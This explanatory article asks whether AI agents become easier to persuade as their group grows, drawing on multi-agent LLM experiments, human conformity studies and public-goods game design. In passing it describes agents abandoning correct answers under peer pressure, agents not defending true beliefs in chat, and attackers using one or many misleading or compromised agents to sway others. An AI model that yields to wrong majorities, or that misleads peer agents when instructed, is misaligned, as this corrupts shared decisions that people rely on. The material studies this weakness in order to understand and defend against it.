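# Does an AI agent's susceptibility to persuasion change with the size of its group?

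## What does it mean for an AI agent to be persuaded in a group, and what counts as the group's size?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage. It calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". This covers programs that search the web or edit files without a person approving each step. Research on persuasion uses "agent" more loosely, for any language model that gives its own answers or takes its own actions, even if it only casts a vote.

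Many AI agents now read what other agents have written before making a decision. Those other agents can persuade them to abandon a right answer or to adopt one. Whether agents are easier to persuade in larger groups depends a good deal on what counts as the group's size.

Large groups of agents already exist. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while sharing notes through a common database, where any of the 999 other agents could read a mistaken note. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists products in which agents working for different people fill one food-delivery cart or work in the same team chat channel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents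 might compound into bad outcomes for a whole system, and a slight readiness to go along with others could be such a quirk. Group size also matters for security, since a designer would like to know whether surrounding one compromised agent with more honest ones helps, and an attacker would like to know whether twenty copies of a bad agent do more than two.

### How an agent "hears" a group

An agent's peers are the other agents whose messages or opinions it can see. Everything it learns from them comes through its prompt, the text that the model continues. Software collects what the peers wrote, adds it to the prompt near the question, and runs the model.

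The group in an experiment can exist only as text in a prompt. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that places the model in a meeting with 19 other people, who must choose by majority vote whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. In the prompt, the model privately prefers the apple and has informally asked two people for their opinions. Their answers appear as two lines of text, each with the word "Banana". The researchers wrote both answers, and no second model is running.

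Other experiments use live peers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five peer agents each answer a question and give a rationale. A sixth agent receives the five responses in random order in its prompt and makes the final decision. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) uses discussions over several rounds. Each agent's prompt contains messages from its neighbours in a communication network, some search results, and a private note that the agent wrote to itself in the previous round. The neighbours may be a small part of the network, so the group that influences an agent can be much smaller than the full group.

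At the other extreme, *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) describes the group to the agent in a single sentence, which states how many of its ten peers have accepted a claim and adds that the rest have not weighed in. The prompt is therefore no longer when seven peers have accepted the claim than when two have.

### Arguments, opinions, and why either might work

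In these experiments, the target is the agent whose change of answer the researchers measure. A persuader is an agent that states or argues for a position the target does not start with. It can be an agent instructed to mislead or an honest agent that has made a mistake.

A persuader can offer reasons or only state an opinion. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) had one language model argue against the position another had just taken, using a set tactic such as a logical appeal or the endorsement of an authority. The banana prompt contains only opinions, so a target that switches has conformed, meaning that it moved toward a position because others hold it. Many experiments combine reasons with pressure to conform. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, each peer gives a rationale with its answer, so a target that gives way to several peers may have been swayed by a plausible argument or by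 the number of peers who gave that answer. Adding a persuader increases both the number of rationales and the number of peers.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published by the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard in 1955, used a version of Solomon Asch's experiments on wrong majorities and gave two reasons why an opinion given without an argument can move people. Informational influence is an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", meaning expectations that create good feeling when one meets them and alienation when one does not. The two usually occur together, but a person can also say things they disbelieve to match the others, or accept an opponent's belief as evidence with no wish to agree.

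Bito and colleagues drew this distinction by varying two sentences in a prompt. They told the model either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see its name and vote, and they counted any extra votes for the peers' fruit under the named ballot as normative conformity. To measure informational influence, they told the model either that the peers had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting or that they had not, and compared the votes. "Normative" here describes how a model's output responds to wording about being watched, and vote counts cannot show whether anything like a wish to fit in causes that response.

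Group size may also matter for different reasons under the two kinds of influence. Five agreeing peers are better evidence than one to the extent that they reached their views separately, since five copies of the same model may repeat the same error. Under social pressure, the peers' independence matters less than how many others will see a dissenting vote, including those who have said nothing.

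### How researchers detect a change

Researchers ask an agent a question before and after it reads the group's messages, then compare the answers. Susceptibility is how far a specified amount of exposure to those messages moves the agent's answer from the one it would have given alone.

The simplest measure of persuasion is the flip rate, the share of trials in which the target changes its answer. If a target rejects a claim in 100 trials when alone and accepts it in 30 of them after reading the group's responses, the flip rate is 30%. Studies differ in how they establish the target's initial answer. Bito and colleagues assign it ("Your current private preference is: Apple"), run each condition 120 times for each number of peers, and report the share of votes that follow the peers. Ko and colleagues use questions with known answers, instruct the persuaders to argue for a wrong one, and compare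 the target's accuracy in the group with its accuracy alone.

An agent can change its answer without being persuaded by its peers, because a model usually picks its words with some randomness and a repeated question can itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore adds a control condition in which the agent reconsiders its answer without any information about its peers. It counts a case as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer in that condition but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' stances. Jeong and colleagues compare persuasive text with neutral text, and insert eight unrelated questions and answers before checking the target's stance a final time. They measure susceptibility as the share of trials in which the change lasts.

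A finer measure uses the probabilities behind the answer. Before a model produces a token, it computes a raw score for every candidate. Banerjee and Moghaddas ask for one word, ADOPT or DECLINE, and take the scores of the first tokens of those two words. If *a* is the score for ADOPT and *d* the score for DECLINE, the probability of adopting is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Equal scores give a 50% probability of ADOPT, a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 88%, and a lead of 2 for DECLINE gives 12%. (The difference *a − d* equals the log-odds, or logit, ln(p/(1−p)).) This probability shows changes that a flip rate misses. If a target goes from 12% to 40%, a model set always to give its likelier answer would output DECLINE both times.

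Whether an agent counts as persuaded can also depend on which of its answers researchers record. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) records both the message each honest agent posts in every round of a chat and its reply to a private question that the other agents cannot see. These can differ because an agent may still give the true answer privately but fail to defend it in the chat.

### A panel of ten agents

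Suppose ten agents review a claim, such as that a certain bridge opened in 1932. One agent, the target, rejects the claim when answering alone. Another, the persuader, accepts it and pushes it. The other eight are bystanders, who take part but do not push the claim. Each agent posts one message and reads everyone else's. The group size, N, is 10, including the target, and the number of persuaders, k, is 1. The persuader share is the proportion of the target's peers who are persuaders, k/(N−1), which here is one in nine.

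If the panel grows to nineteen, the target's peers double from nine to eighteen. The table shows three ways this can happen, and one change that keeps the panel the same size.

| Panel | Group size (N) | Messages from persuaders (k) | Messages from bystanders | Persuader share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting panel | 10 | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Nine more persuaders | 19 | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Nine more bystanders | 19 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
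| Everyone in proportion | 19 | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| Three bystanders become persuaders | 10 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

In three of these rows, the group grows from ten to nineteen. In one, the persuaders become a majority; in another, the lone persuader is one voice among eighteen; and in the third, the balance of opinion does not change. In the last row, opposition to the target quadruples even though the group does not grow.

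A larger group can also mean more targets for one persuader. If the persuader writes to each target privately, each target reads one message whether there are nine targets or eighteen, and the prompt is the same in both cases unless it mentions the size of the audience. With eighteen targets, the persuader may win over twice as many agents even though no agent has become easier to persuade. If the targets can read one another's messages, they are also bystanders to each other, and those that accept the claim become persuaders, so k changes during the discussion.

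Bystanders also differ between experiments. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, the peers who are not persuaders try to answer the question correctly, so many of them will argue for the target's side. Adding nine of these peers gives the target nine more texts, most of which probably support its position. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's prompt, the bystanders have expressed no view, so adding nine might change only a number in one sentence.

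The target also has more to read in a larger panel. In all three panels of nineteen, it reads eighteen messages per round instead of the nine it would read in a panel of ten, and the difference adds up over rounds. *Believed but Not Said* runs its ten-agent discussions for 16 rounds. If every member posted in each of those rounds, the target would read 144 messages from others in a panel of ten and 288 in a panel of nineteen. Models recall details less accurately from longer contexts, as Anthropic's guide notes, so a persuader's message could lose force because more text surrounds it. A designer can hold the total number of messages fixed, but then each member speaks less often as the panel grows. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) notes more generally that when earlier experiments varied a group's size or composition, they also changed how often each pair of agents interacted.

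The newcomers may also run on the target's own model or on a stronger one, and the prompt may present them as colleagues or as outsiders. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tests whether a wrong answer influences the target more when it comes from the target's own group.

Published experiments do not always distinguish these quantities. The banana prompt describes a meeting of 20 but includes only two peers' opinions. Both peers favour the banana, so the persuaders supply all of the opinions that the target reads but make up only about a tenth of the other people in the meeting. Bito and colleagues use N for the number of peers consulted, which is k in the panel's notation.

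### Three comparisons

Most of the evidence on agents comes from one of three comparisons. One is to add persuaders, as an attacker could by running more copies of a bad agent. Ko and colleagues do this by replacing the target's five peers with persuaders, from none up to all five. The group stays the same size and the target always reads five opinions, but the number of persuaders and their share of the peers rise together, so their effects can't be separated.

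Another approach keeps one persuader and adds other agents around it, as in a system with a single compromised agent. The persuader then makes up a smaller share of the group. If it becomes less persuasive, the cause could be that smaller share, the newcomers' arguments, or the longer prompt.

The remaining comparison keeps the proportions and enlarges the whole. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) runs groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 agents in which 80% privately oppose a policy and 20% support it. The supporters go from two to eight while their proportion of the group stays fixed. (From where a single opponent sits the share does slip a little, because no agent is its own peer: two supporters among nine others is 22%, and eight among thirty-nine is 21%.)

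The three comparisons can consistently give different answers. A target that responded only to the share of persuaders would yield more often in the first comparison, less often in the second, and equally often in the third. A target that responded only to the number of persuaders would yield more often in the first and third, and equally often in the second.

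## How does conformity in people depend on the size of the majority?

Psychologists usually study this by placing one person, the target, in front of a group that unanimously disagrees with them, and then varying the size of the group. All of the target's peers are persuaders, so the persuader share is 100% at every size. People still yield at different rates to one opponent and to fifteen, so they aren't responding only to that share. Most of the argument in this field is about the shape of the curve relating conformity to the number of opponents.

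### One person against a unanimous group

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine college students judged which of three lines on one card matched the line on another. The two wrong lines differed from it by at least three-quarters of an inch. The students answered aloud in seating order. All but one were confederates, people working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student didn't know this and sat near the end, so he heard most of the others before he answered.

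People who matched the lines on their own made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the majority gave a wrong answer, 123 students agreed with it in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter of the students never agreed with it, while some did nearly every time.

In another series, Asch varied the number of opponents from 1 to 15. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. The rate changed little with more opponents: 35.1% with four, 35.2% with six, 37.1% with seven, 35.1% with nine and 31.2% with fifteen.

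In *Group Size and Conformity* (2005), the psychologist Rod Bond quotes Asch's explanation for this plateau. Asch reasoned that a person can dismiss one or two odd answers as quirks, but that three people who agree look like a fair sample, "symbolic of what any portion of humanity might perceive", and that a fourth only confirms that the sample was fair.

One ally affected how often Asch's subjects erred far more than a dozen extra opponents did. When one other person in the room answered correctly, subjects erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority. (*The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latané and Wolf, 1981) reports a smaller effect, using earlier figures from Asch's 1952 book, in which a partner cut conformity from 33% to 13%.) A dissenter who answered incorrectly also weakened the majority's influence. One who always chose a worse line than the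 majority's brought errors down to 9%, and one who chose a line between the majority's and the correct one reduced the majority's effect by about a third.

Asch also had the ally join the majority after six trials. Errors then jumped to about the level among subjects who had faced a unanimous group from the start. When the ally instead left the room, supposedly to meet the dean, errors rose less.

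If one of the seven opponents in a group of eight becomes an ally, the share of persuaders among the other members falls only from 100% to 86%. A conformity curve measured with unanimous groups may therefore be inaccurate for divided ones.

### Later experiments disagree about the plateau

Harold Gerard, Roland Wilhelmy and Edward Conolley tried to repeat the size series in 1968. Their 154 students judged lines in a Crutchfield apparatus, in which each person sits in a separate booth and sees what are supposedly the others' answers on a panel. The students' own answers were private. According to Latané and Wolf, conformity kept rising as the number of opponents went from one to seven, and a straight line accounted for 61% of the variation in average conformity across those sizes.

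Latané and Wolf suggest that these students were younger than Asch's and trusted their eyes less, though Bond lists them as undergraduates. Bond also points out that the subjects facing even-numbered majorities were all male and those facing odd-numbered ones were all female, a flaw that earlier reviewers had missed. Alternating the sexes would produce a zigzag more readily than a steady rise, so it casts more doubt on the shape of the curve than on its direction.

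Asch's series has problems too, because his reports of it disagree. Bond compared them and found that the largest majority is 16 people in the 1951 paper but 10 to 15 in the reprint a year later. The 1951 paper also gives results for a majority of eight, while the 1955 article gives them for seven and nine but not eight.

A much larger experiment used opinions instead of line lengths. Latané and Davis gave students on the Ohio State University campus a questionnaire about the quality of local newspapers. Students answered the question on each of its four pages by signing their names in a "Yes" or "No" column. Some pages already had 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 signatures, all in one column, which was "Yes" as often as "No". Latané and Wolf report that 1,008 people completed the forms and that 68% of responses were in the column that already had signatures. Half would have been there anyway, so the signatures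 moved the other 18 points, or 36% of the people who would otherwise have signed the opposite column. A single signature moved 20% of such people, and the proportion kept rising up to 12 signatures.

This looks like good evidence against a plateau at three, but it is not conclusive. According to Bond's summary of the literature, Stang (1976) also showed people the opinions of an absent majority. The 300 students conformed more when the majority had four people than when there was no majority, but no more when it had eight or twelve than when it had four.

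In 1969, Stanley Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz had crowds of 1 to 15 confederates look up at a window on a New York street and recorded how passers-by responded. Larger crowds drew more imitators, but the gains shrank as the crowd grew. Looking up takes almost no effort and contradicts no belief, and fifteen people staring at a window are easier to notice than one, so the results reflect visibility as well as influence. Gallup and colleagues later filmed how people follow one another's gaze. *What are you looking at?*, National Geographic's account of that work, reports that the crowd's gaze was only weakly contagious, with no obvious tipping point at which everyone joined in.

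### Why Bond finds no single curve

Bond found only 16 studies that varied the size of a unanimous majority facing one person, and more than half of them used at most four opponents. A meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments, can also use experiments that each tested a single size, for example by comparing those with three opponents to those with eight. But such experiments also differ in other ways, so a difference in their results may not be due to the size of the majority.

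To limit this, Bond used only experiments with Asch's line task and a lone subject, 125 in all. Most came from a 1996 meta-analysis of culture and conformity by Bond and Smith, who had found that conformity varied with several factors, including the proportion of women among the subjects, the date of the study, the ambiguity of the lines and the country's values. Bond adjusted for these. He measured conformity as the difference in average errors between people under group pressure and people without it, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals) of errors among those under pressure. The average across all the experiments was 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect.

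Bond then estimated how much each added opponent changed this figure. The estimates separate face-to-face groups from groups in booths, and private answers from those the majority would learn about. They leave out the few experiments with a single opponent.

| Setting | Experiments | Change in conformity per added opponent (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face, public answer | 79 | +0.06 |
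| Face to face, private answer | 4 | −0.14 |
| Booths, public answer | 28 | +0.03 |
| Booths, private answer | 10 | +0.09 |

The size of the majority had little effect on public answers. In the face-to-face experiments, the averages for majorities of three to seven lay between 0.58 and 1.12 in no clear order, which gives Asch some support. Conformity rose more steeply with the size of the majority when people answered privately in booths. When people answered privately after facing the majority in person, they conformed less as the majority grew.

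Bond uses Deutsch and Gerard's two kinds of influence to explain why there is no common curve. Someone who must answer aloud in front of the group is under normative pressure, and a small majority may already exert nearly all of it. Someone who answers privately from a booth has less reason to please the group and can treat the others' answers as evidence, which keeps accumulating as the majority grows. The negative slope may reflect suspicion, because it is much stranger for eight people to misjudge an obvious line than for two. It may also reflect reactance, in which people resist in private the pressure they gave in to publicly.

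The argument is plausible, but the private rows rest on fourteen experiments, and the surprising result comes entirely from four of them. One experiment in Bond's review also provides contrary evidence. Insko and colleagues (1985) compared one opponent with four in a colour-judging task and found that size mattered more when the answers were public.

When Bond looked only at majorities of two or more, none of the proposed curves fitted significantly better than a straight line. The curve appears mainly when researchers include the control condition with no opponents, and sometimes when they include a single opponent, which explains why earlier researchers had been so sure of it. The effect of facing a group at all is therefore separate from the effect of making that group larger.

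### A law of diminishing returns

In Latané's social impact theory (1981), persuaders' impact on a target depends on their strength (status, power or ability), their immediacy (closeness in space or time) and their number. These three factors multiply, which Latané and Wolf write as I = f(SIN), so an extra person adds more impact when the people involved are powerful or near.

With strength and immediacy fixed, the theory has a simple law for number. Latané and Wolf write N for the number of sources, which is k here:

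I = s × k^t

The constant s is the impact of one persuader, and t is the size exponent, which researchers have since estimated for AI agents. The theory requires t to be less than 1, so each added persuader adds less impact than the one before.

With t = 0.5, impact grows as the square root of the number of persuaders. Adding a second persuader increases the impact by about 41% (√2 ≈ 1.41), while adding a tenth increases it by only about 5% (√10/√9 ≈ 1.05). Doubling the impact takes four times as many persuaders.

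Latané and Wolf fitted this law to several sets of results. In Gerard's experiment, the best curve was about 14√k, which gives 14% conformity with one opponent and 37% with seven. It accounted for 80% of the variation among the averages. For the signatures on the newspaper questionnaire, the exponent was 0.38 and the constant was 24. The closest fit came from an experiment in which people read one-word descriptions of a stranger, each from a different acquaintance, and rated how much they would like that person on a scale of −100 to +100. When the descriptions were all positive or all negative, the first description moved the rating by about 22 points, and the total shift grew roughly as the square root of the number of descriptions.

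Asch's figures fit the theory less well. The theory predicts that the first opponent should have the greatest effect, but in Asch's series the first had almost none. Latané and Wolf acknowledge this and suggest that confident students needed a certain amount of pressure before they would yield at all, so the first two confederates wore down their resistance. No single exponent can describe the series, because the error rate rose about as fast as k squared (t ≈ 2) between one opponent and three, then did not rise from three to fifteen (t ≈ 0).

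The law also has no upper limit. The formula 14√k predicts more than 100% conformity at 52 opponents. Impact need not be measured as a percentage, but the fitted curves use percentages, so they cannot hold far beyond the majority sizes tested.

### Two curves that level off

Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod proposed an S-shaped curve in 1984. For one target facing a unanimous group, Bond gives it as

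I = exp(−4 × exp(−k^1.175))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. (The printed exponent is 1.75, but Bond found that 1.175 better reproduces the published results.) The value is 0.02 with no opponents, 0.23 with one, 0.66 with two and 0.90 with three, and it then creeps towards a limit of 1. The second opponent adds the most, and from about the fifth onward the additions are negligible.

Brian Mullen's 1983 formula comes from a theory of attention in which people who stand out from a group become more self-aware and try harder to meet the group's standard. Mullen measured how far someone stands out by the Other-Total Ratio, the number of people in the opposing subgroup divided by the total number present. For a lone target facing k opponents, the ratio is k/(k + 1), which rises from one-half with one opponent to three-quarters with three and approaches 1 as k grows. Unlike the persuader share,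 Mullen's ratio counts the target, so it rises with the number of opponents even when they are unanimous.

Garold Stasser and James Davis derived the same ratio in 1981 from a theory of group discussion. According to Bond, they used the ratio itself when influence is only informational, and squared it when influence is also normative, because a person must then both receive a message and yield to it, and each step depends on how much of the group supports the message.

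The table compares the laws' predictions with Asch's error rates. Each column is scaled to match his figure for three opponents, so the columns differ only in how the error rate changes with the number of opponents.

| Opponents (k) | Asch's result | Power law, t = 0.5 | S-shaped curve | Other-Total Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 18% | 8% | 21% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 26% | 23% | 28% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
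| 4 | 35.1% | 37% | 34% | 34% |
| 6 | 35.2% | 45% | 35% | 36% |
| 9 | 35.1% | 55% | 35% | 38% |
| 15 | 31.2% | 71% | 35% | 40% |

The S-shaped curve fits Asch's results best, though it too overstates the effect of one or two opponents. The laws' predictions differ most for a single opponent and for large groups, but most experiments have used sizes in between. Of Bond's 125 experiments, 49 used three opponents and 22 used four, and at those sizes the predictions are within three percentage points of each other. None used more than nine opponents, apart from Asch's largest group.

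Mullen's meta-analysis and Tanford and Penrod's each found that the researchers' own formula outperformed Latané's. Bond gives little weight to either result. Mullen's twelve studies included some of people joining queues and stopping to gawk, and Tanford and Penrod combined studies of majorities with studies of minorities, so a single curve may mix different kinds of influence.

Jennifer Campbell and Patricia Fairey suggested in 1989 that both kinds of curve could be right under different conditions. As Bond reports their argument, informational influence should show diminishing returns from the start, because the first source gives the most information and later ones largely repeat it. Normative influence should be S-shaped, because disagreeing with one equal is common and carries no stigma, while disagreeing with three is awkward. In their own experiment, people estimated numbers of dots.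 The first opponent made more difference than the next two when subjects had little chance to see the dots and the opponents' answer was only moderately wrong. The next two made more difference when subjects had a good view and the answer was far off. Asch's lines were easy to see and his majority was flagrantly wrong, so this account predicts an S-shaped curve for his experiment.

### When several people face the same persuaders

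In everything so far, the target stands alone. Social impact theory has a separate rule for a target who belongs to a group that someone outside it is trying to influence. Latané (1979) compares the situation to an emergency with several witnesses, among whom responsibility for helping seems to be divided. Latané and Wolf write the rule as a power law with a negative exponent. If m people face the same persuader, the impact on each is

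I = s × m^(−t)

With t = 0.5, each of four targets feels half the pressure that a lone target would. The persuader may still win over more people in total, because the pressure on all four adds up to twice the pressure on one. Constantine Sedikides and Jeffrey Jackson tested the rule in a zoo's birdhouse in 1990. An experimenter told visitors not to lean on a railing, and visitors in larger parties, of up to six people, were less likely to comply.

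When a group is divided, both rules apply, and Latané and Wolf describe two ways of combining them. A target who belongs to neither side should respond to the difference between the two sides' impacts. They found this pattern in the one-word descriptions of strangers, where people seemed to subtract the weaker influence from the stronger. A target who already belongs to one side should respond to the opposing side's impact divided by their own side's impact, because the others on their side share the pressure.

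Neither version predicts as large a drop in conformity as Asch found when a subject had an ally. Suppose one of seven opponents in a group of eight changes sides, and let t = 0.5. By subtraction, the pressure drops from √7 to √6 − √1, which is 55% of its old value. By division, it drops from √7 to √6/√2, or 65% of its old value. Mullen's ratio falls only from 7/8 to 6/8, or 86% of its old value. Asch's subjects erred a quarter as often with an ally, or about two-fifths as often by the earlier figures. The formulas treat the ally as one more person to count, but Asch thought that the break in unanimity was what mattered.

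Experiments on minorities have a further problem, because participants who are persuaded can then influence the others. Charlan Nemeth, Joel Wachtler and Jeffrey Endicott (1977) put six ordinary participants together with one to four confederates who called blue slides "blue-green". Every number of confederates had some effect. Three had more effect than one or two, but the effect of four did not differ significantly from the others. Latané and Wolf found that a square-root law fitted slightly better than a straight line. They also warn that, because everyone answered aloud, each participant who said "blue-green" changed the ratio of the two sides for everyone else.

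### Counting heads or counting sources

People who agree may have reached their view separately or copied one another, and David Wilder tested whether this possibility affects how persuasive they are. *Homogeneity of Jurors* (Wilder, 1978) summarises two experiments, published the year before, in which people watched a videotape of speakers giving their opinions. The speakers and arguments stayed the same, and only the description of how the speakers were related changed. Six speakers had the least influence when viewers thought of them as one group of six, more as two groups of three, and the most as three groups of two.

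The jury experiment in the 1978 paper shows the same pattern. Wilder played 144 students a tape of eight jurors who all blamed a mother after a vaporizer set fire to her child's blanket. Each juror cited a different part of the evidence. Some students believed that the jurors were all of one race and one type of occupation, while others heard that there were two or four kinds of juror. The average ratings of the mother's responsibility on a 12-point scale were 7.1 to 7.6 with one kind of juror, 8.6 to 9.1 with two and 9.8 with four. Ratings of the jurors' independence also rose with the number of kinds. Every student heard the same tape, so the arguments cannot explain the difference.

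*Judging a Group by Sampling Members* (Hofmann and Windschitl, 2008) later reported that splitting a group can also make it seem larger. Students read the opinions of 27 committee members one at a time, 15 for a proposal and 12 against. When the 12 opponents belonged to one church, students in the first experiment remembered about 11.6 of them on average. When the opponents came from three churches, the estimates for the three added up to 16.1, more than the 12.1 that the same students gave for the actual majority. Hofmann and Windschitl attribute this to imperfect memory, which pulls the remembered size of each category toward the average, so all three small categories seem larger than they are. Wilder's participants had the group's size in front of them, so miscounting probably does not explain his results, but it could matter wherever people meet opinions one by one.

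Ignoring copied opinions is also what a rational person would do. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the target has no initial view, and each persuader is right 60% of the time. One persuader's opinion makes the odds 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of their answer. If the persuaders judge independently, each one who agrees multiplies the odds by 1.5:

odds after k independent persuaders = starting odds × 1.5^k

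Two independent persuaders who agree raise the probability from 60% to 69%, three raise it to 77%, and ten raise it to 98%. If nine of the ten copy the other, the probability stays at 60%. Each independent source adds the same amount on the logit scale (here ln 1.5, about 0.41), and a pure copy adds nothing. If members of the same group only echoed one another, Wilder's three arrangements of six people would count as one, two and three sources, which puts them in the order he found.

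Most real groups lie between these extremes. When people estimate a number and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, a standard result in statistics is that the average of k estimates is as accurate as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, three people are worth 1.9 independent estimates, fifteen are worth 2.9, and no crowd is worth more than 3.3. A plateau after a few opponents could therefore be a sensible response to people who are likely to share their mistakes. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong draws on Wilder for a similar explanation: once several people look like a single group, one more member tells an observer little.

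Independent evidence can also produce an S-shaped curve without social pressure. Suppose the target starts out 90% sure that the persuaders are wrong. The first independent persuader raises the target's estimate of the probability that they are right from 10% to 14%, while the sixth raises it from 46% to 56%. Later persuaders add less as the estimate nears 100%. Campbell and Fairey's prediction of diminishing returns for informational influence therefore depends on how redundant the sources are and how confident the target is at the start. The shape of a curve alone is weak evidence about which kind of influence produced it.

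The rational account also can't explain everything that happened in Asch's classroom. In interviews afterwards, many subjects who had gone along with the majority told Asch that they had suspected the others of being "sheep" who followed the first to answer. On the rational account, that suspicion should have protected them, because people who all copy one answer count as only one opinion. They yielded anyway, some because they took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide.

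### What the laws predict for a growing panel

These accounts make different predictions for the three comparisons described earlier. The table applies them to the same panel of ten, but with people in it and with the eight bystanders openly siding with the target. It shows the persuaders' impact on the target after each way of growing the panel to nineteen, as a multiple of their impact in the panel of ten. The power laws use t = 0.5. Doubling both camps makes two persuaders and sixteen supporters.

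| Account | Nine more persuaders | Nine more supporters of the target | Both camps doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, counting persuaders only | 3.2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| S-shaped curve, counting persuaders only | 4.4 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Power law, divided among the target's side | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Other-Total Ratio | 5.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

(Applying the S-shaped curve here is a simplification, because the formula above is for a unanimous majority.)

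All four accounts predict that more persuaders will have more impact, so an experiment that only adds persuaders can hardly tell them apart unless it measures precisely how impact grows with the number of persuaders. Adding supporters of the target separates accounts in which impact depends only on the number of persuaders from those in which it also depends on the size of the target's side. When both sides double, the predictions range from almost no change to nearly three times the impact.

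The rational account is hard to place in the table because it adds up evidence on both sides. If everyone judges independently and equally well, the balance of evidence depends on the number of persuaders minus the number of supporters. That difference is −7 in the original panel, +2 with nine more persuaders, −16 with nine more supporters, and −14 when both camps double. Doubling both camps should therefore make this target harder to persuade, because the side that is already ahead gains more evidence. If the persuaders had outnumbered the supporters by six to three, doubling both camps would have made the target easier to persuade. Subtracting one side's impact from the other's, as Latané and Wolf do for an uncommitted target, also favours the larger camp, but doubling both camps then multiplies its lead by 1.4 instead of 2.

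These predictions change if the newcomers repeat the original persuader or say nothing. Nine newcomers who repeat the persuader would not move a rational target, though they might move one that feels normative pressure. Nine silent bystanders would influence the target only through normative pressure, unless the target takes their silence for doubt or agreement.

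## What do public goods experiments teach about measuring the effect of group size?

Enlarging a group nearly always changes something besides the number of people in it. Economists met this problem when they studied whether people in large groups contribute less to shared projects, and they found a way to separate the effect of numbers from the effect of incentives. Their experiments don't involve persuasion, but studies of panels of AI agents face the same design problem.

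### The game and its payoff

In a public goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number m and divides the result equally among all N players, including those who gave nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, use the standard payoff. A player who starts with e tokens and contributes c of them ends the round with

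payoff = (e − c) + (m/N) × (everyone's contributions added together)

The fraction m/N is the marginal per capita return (or "return"), the amount each player receives for each token anyone contributes. If the return is below 1, a contributor gets back less than the token they gave up, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. If m is above 1, the group gains from every contribution. The game is a dilemma when both conditions hold.

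Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and m is 2, so the return is 0.5. If they all contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 160 and each player gets 40. If they all keep their tokens, each has 20. If three contribute and one doesn't, the contributors end up with 30 tokens each and the free-rider with 50.

### Two ways to enlarge the group

An experimenter who enlarges the group must either keep the multiplier m fixed or raise it. If m stays at 2 while the group grows from four players to forty, each player's return from a contributed token falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Contributing a token then costs a player 0.95 tokens instead of 0.5, which is a good reason to contribute less even if group size itself has no effect. Keeping the return fixed requires raising m in proportion to the number of players, and the group then gains far more from each token.

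| Players (N) | Multiplier (m) | Return (m/N) | Group's total return per token | Contributors needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 (50%) |
| 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 2 | 20 (50%) |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 4 (100%) |
| 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 12 | 4 (10%) |

The last column shows how many players must contribute before the contributors are at least as well off as if nobody had, which is 1 divided by the return, rounded up. With a fixed multiplier, this is the same proportion of the group at any size, here half, whereas with a fixed return it is the same number of players, here four, or everyone in the small group but only one player in ten in the large one.

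Both designs change something besides the number of players, because changing N must also change m or the return. Experimenters can also test very low returns only in large groups. Four players with a return of 0.05 would together get back only 0.2 tokens for each token contributed, so they would have no reason to cooperate.

### What happened to the belief that large groups free-ride more

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to provide less of a shared good than small ones, partly because each member receives a smaller fraction of the benefit. His argument therefore involves two changes at once, more members and a smaller return to each.

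In 1988, Mark Isaac and James Walker separated the effect of group size from the effect of the return on contributions by running smaller and larger groups, each at a low and a high return. Contributions depended strongly on the return. When a larger group also meant a lower return, people contributed less, as Olson would expect. But at the same return, people in larger groups contributed no less than people in smaller ones.

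In 1994, they and Arlington Williams extended the comparison to groups of up to 100 people. A laboratory session could not easily hold that many, so in many of these experiments students made decisions over several days and earned course credit instead of cash. The large groups still did not free-ride more than small ones at the same return.

Olson's conclusion can therefore still hold when members have to divide a benefit, because each member's share shrinks as the group grows. It has much weaker support when an additional user doesn't reduce what the others get, as with a radio broadcast.

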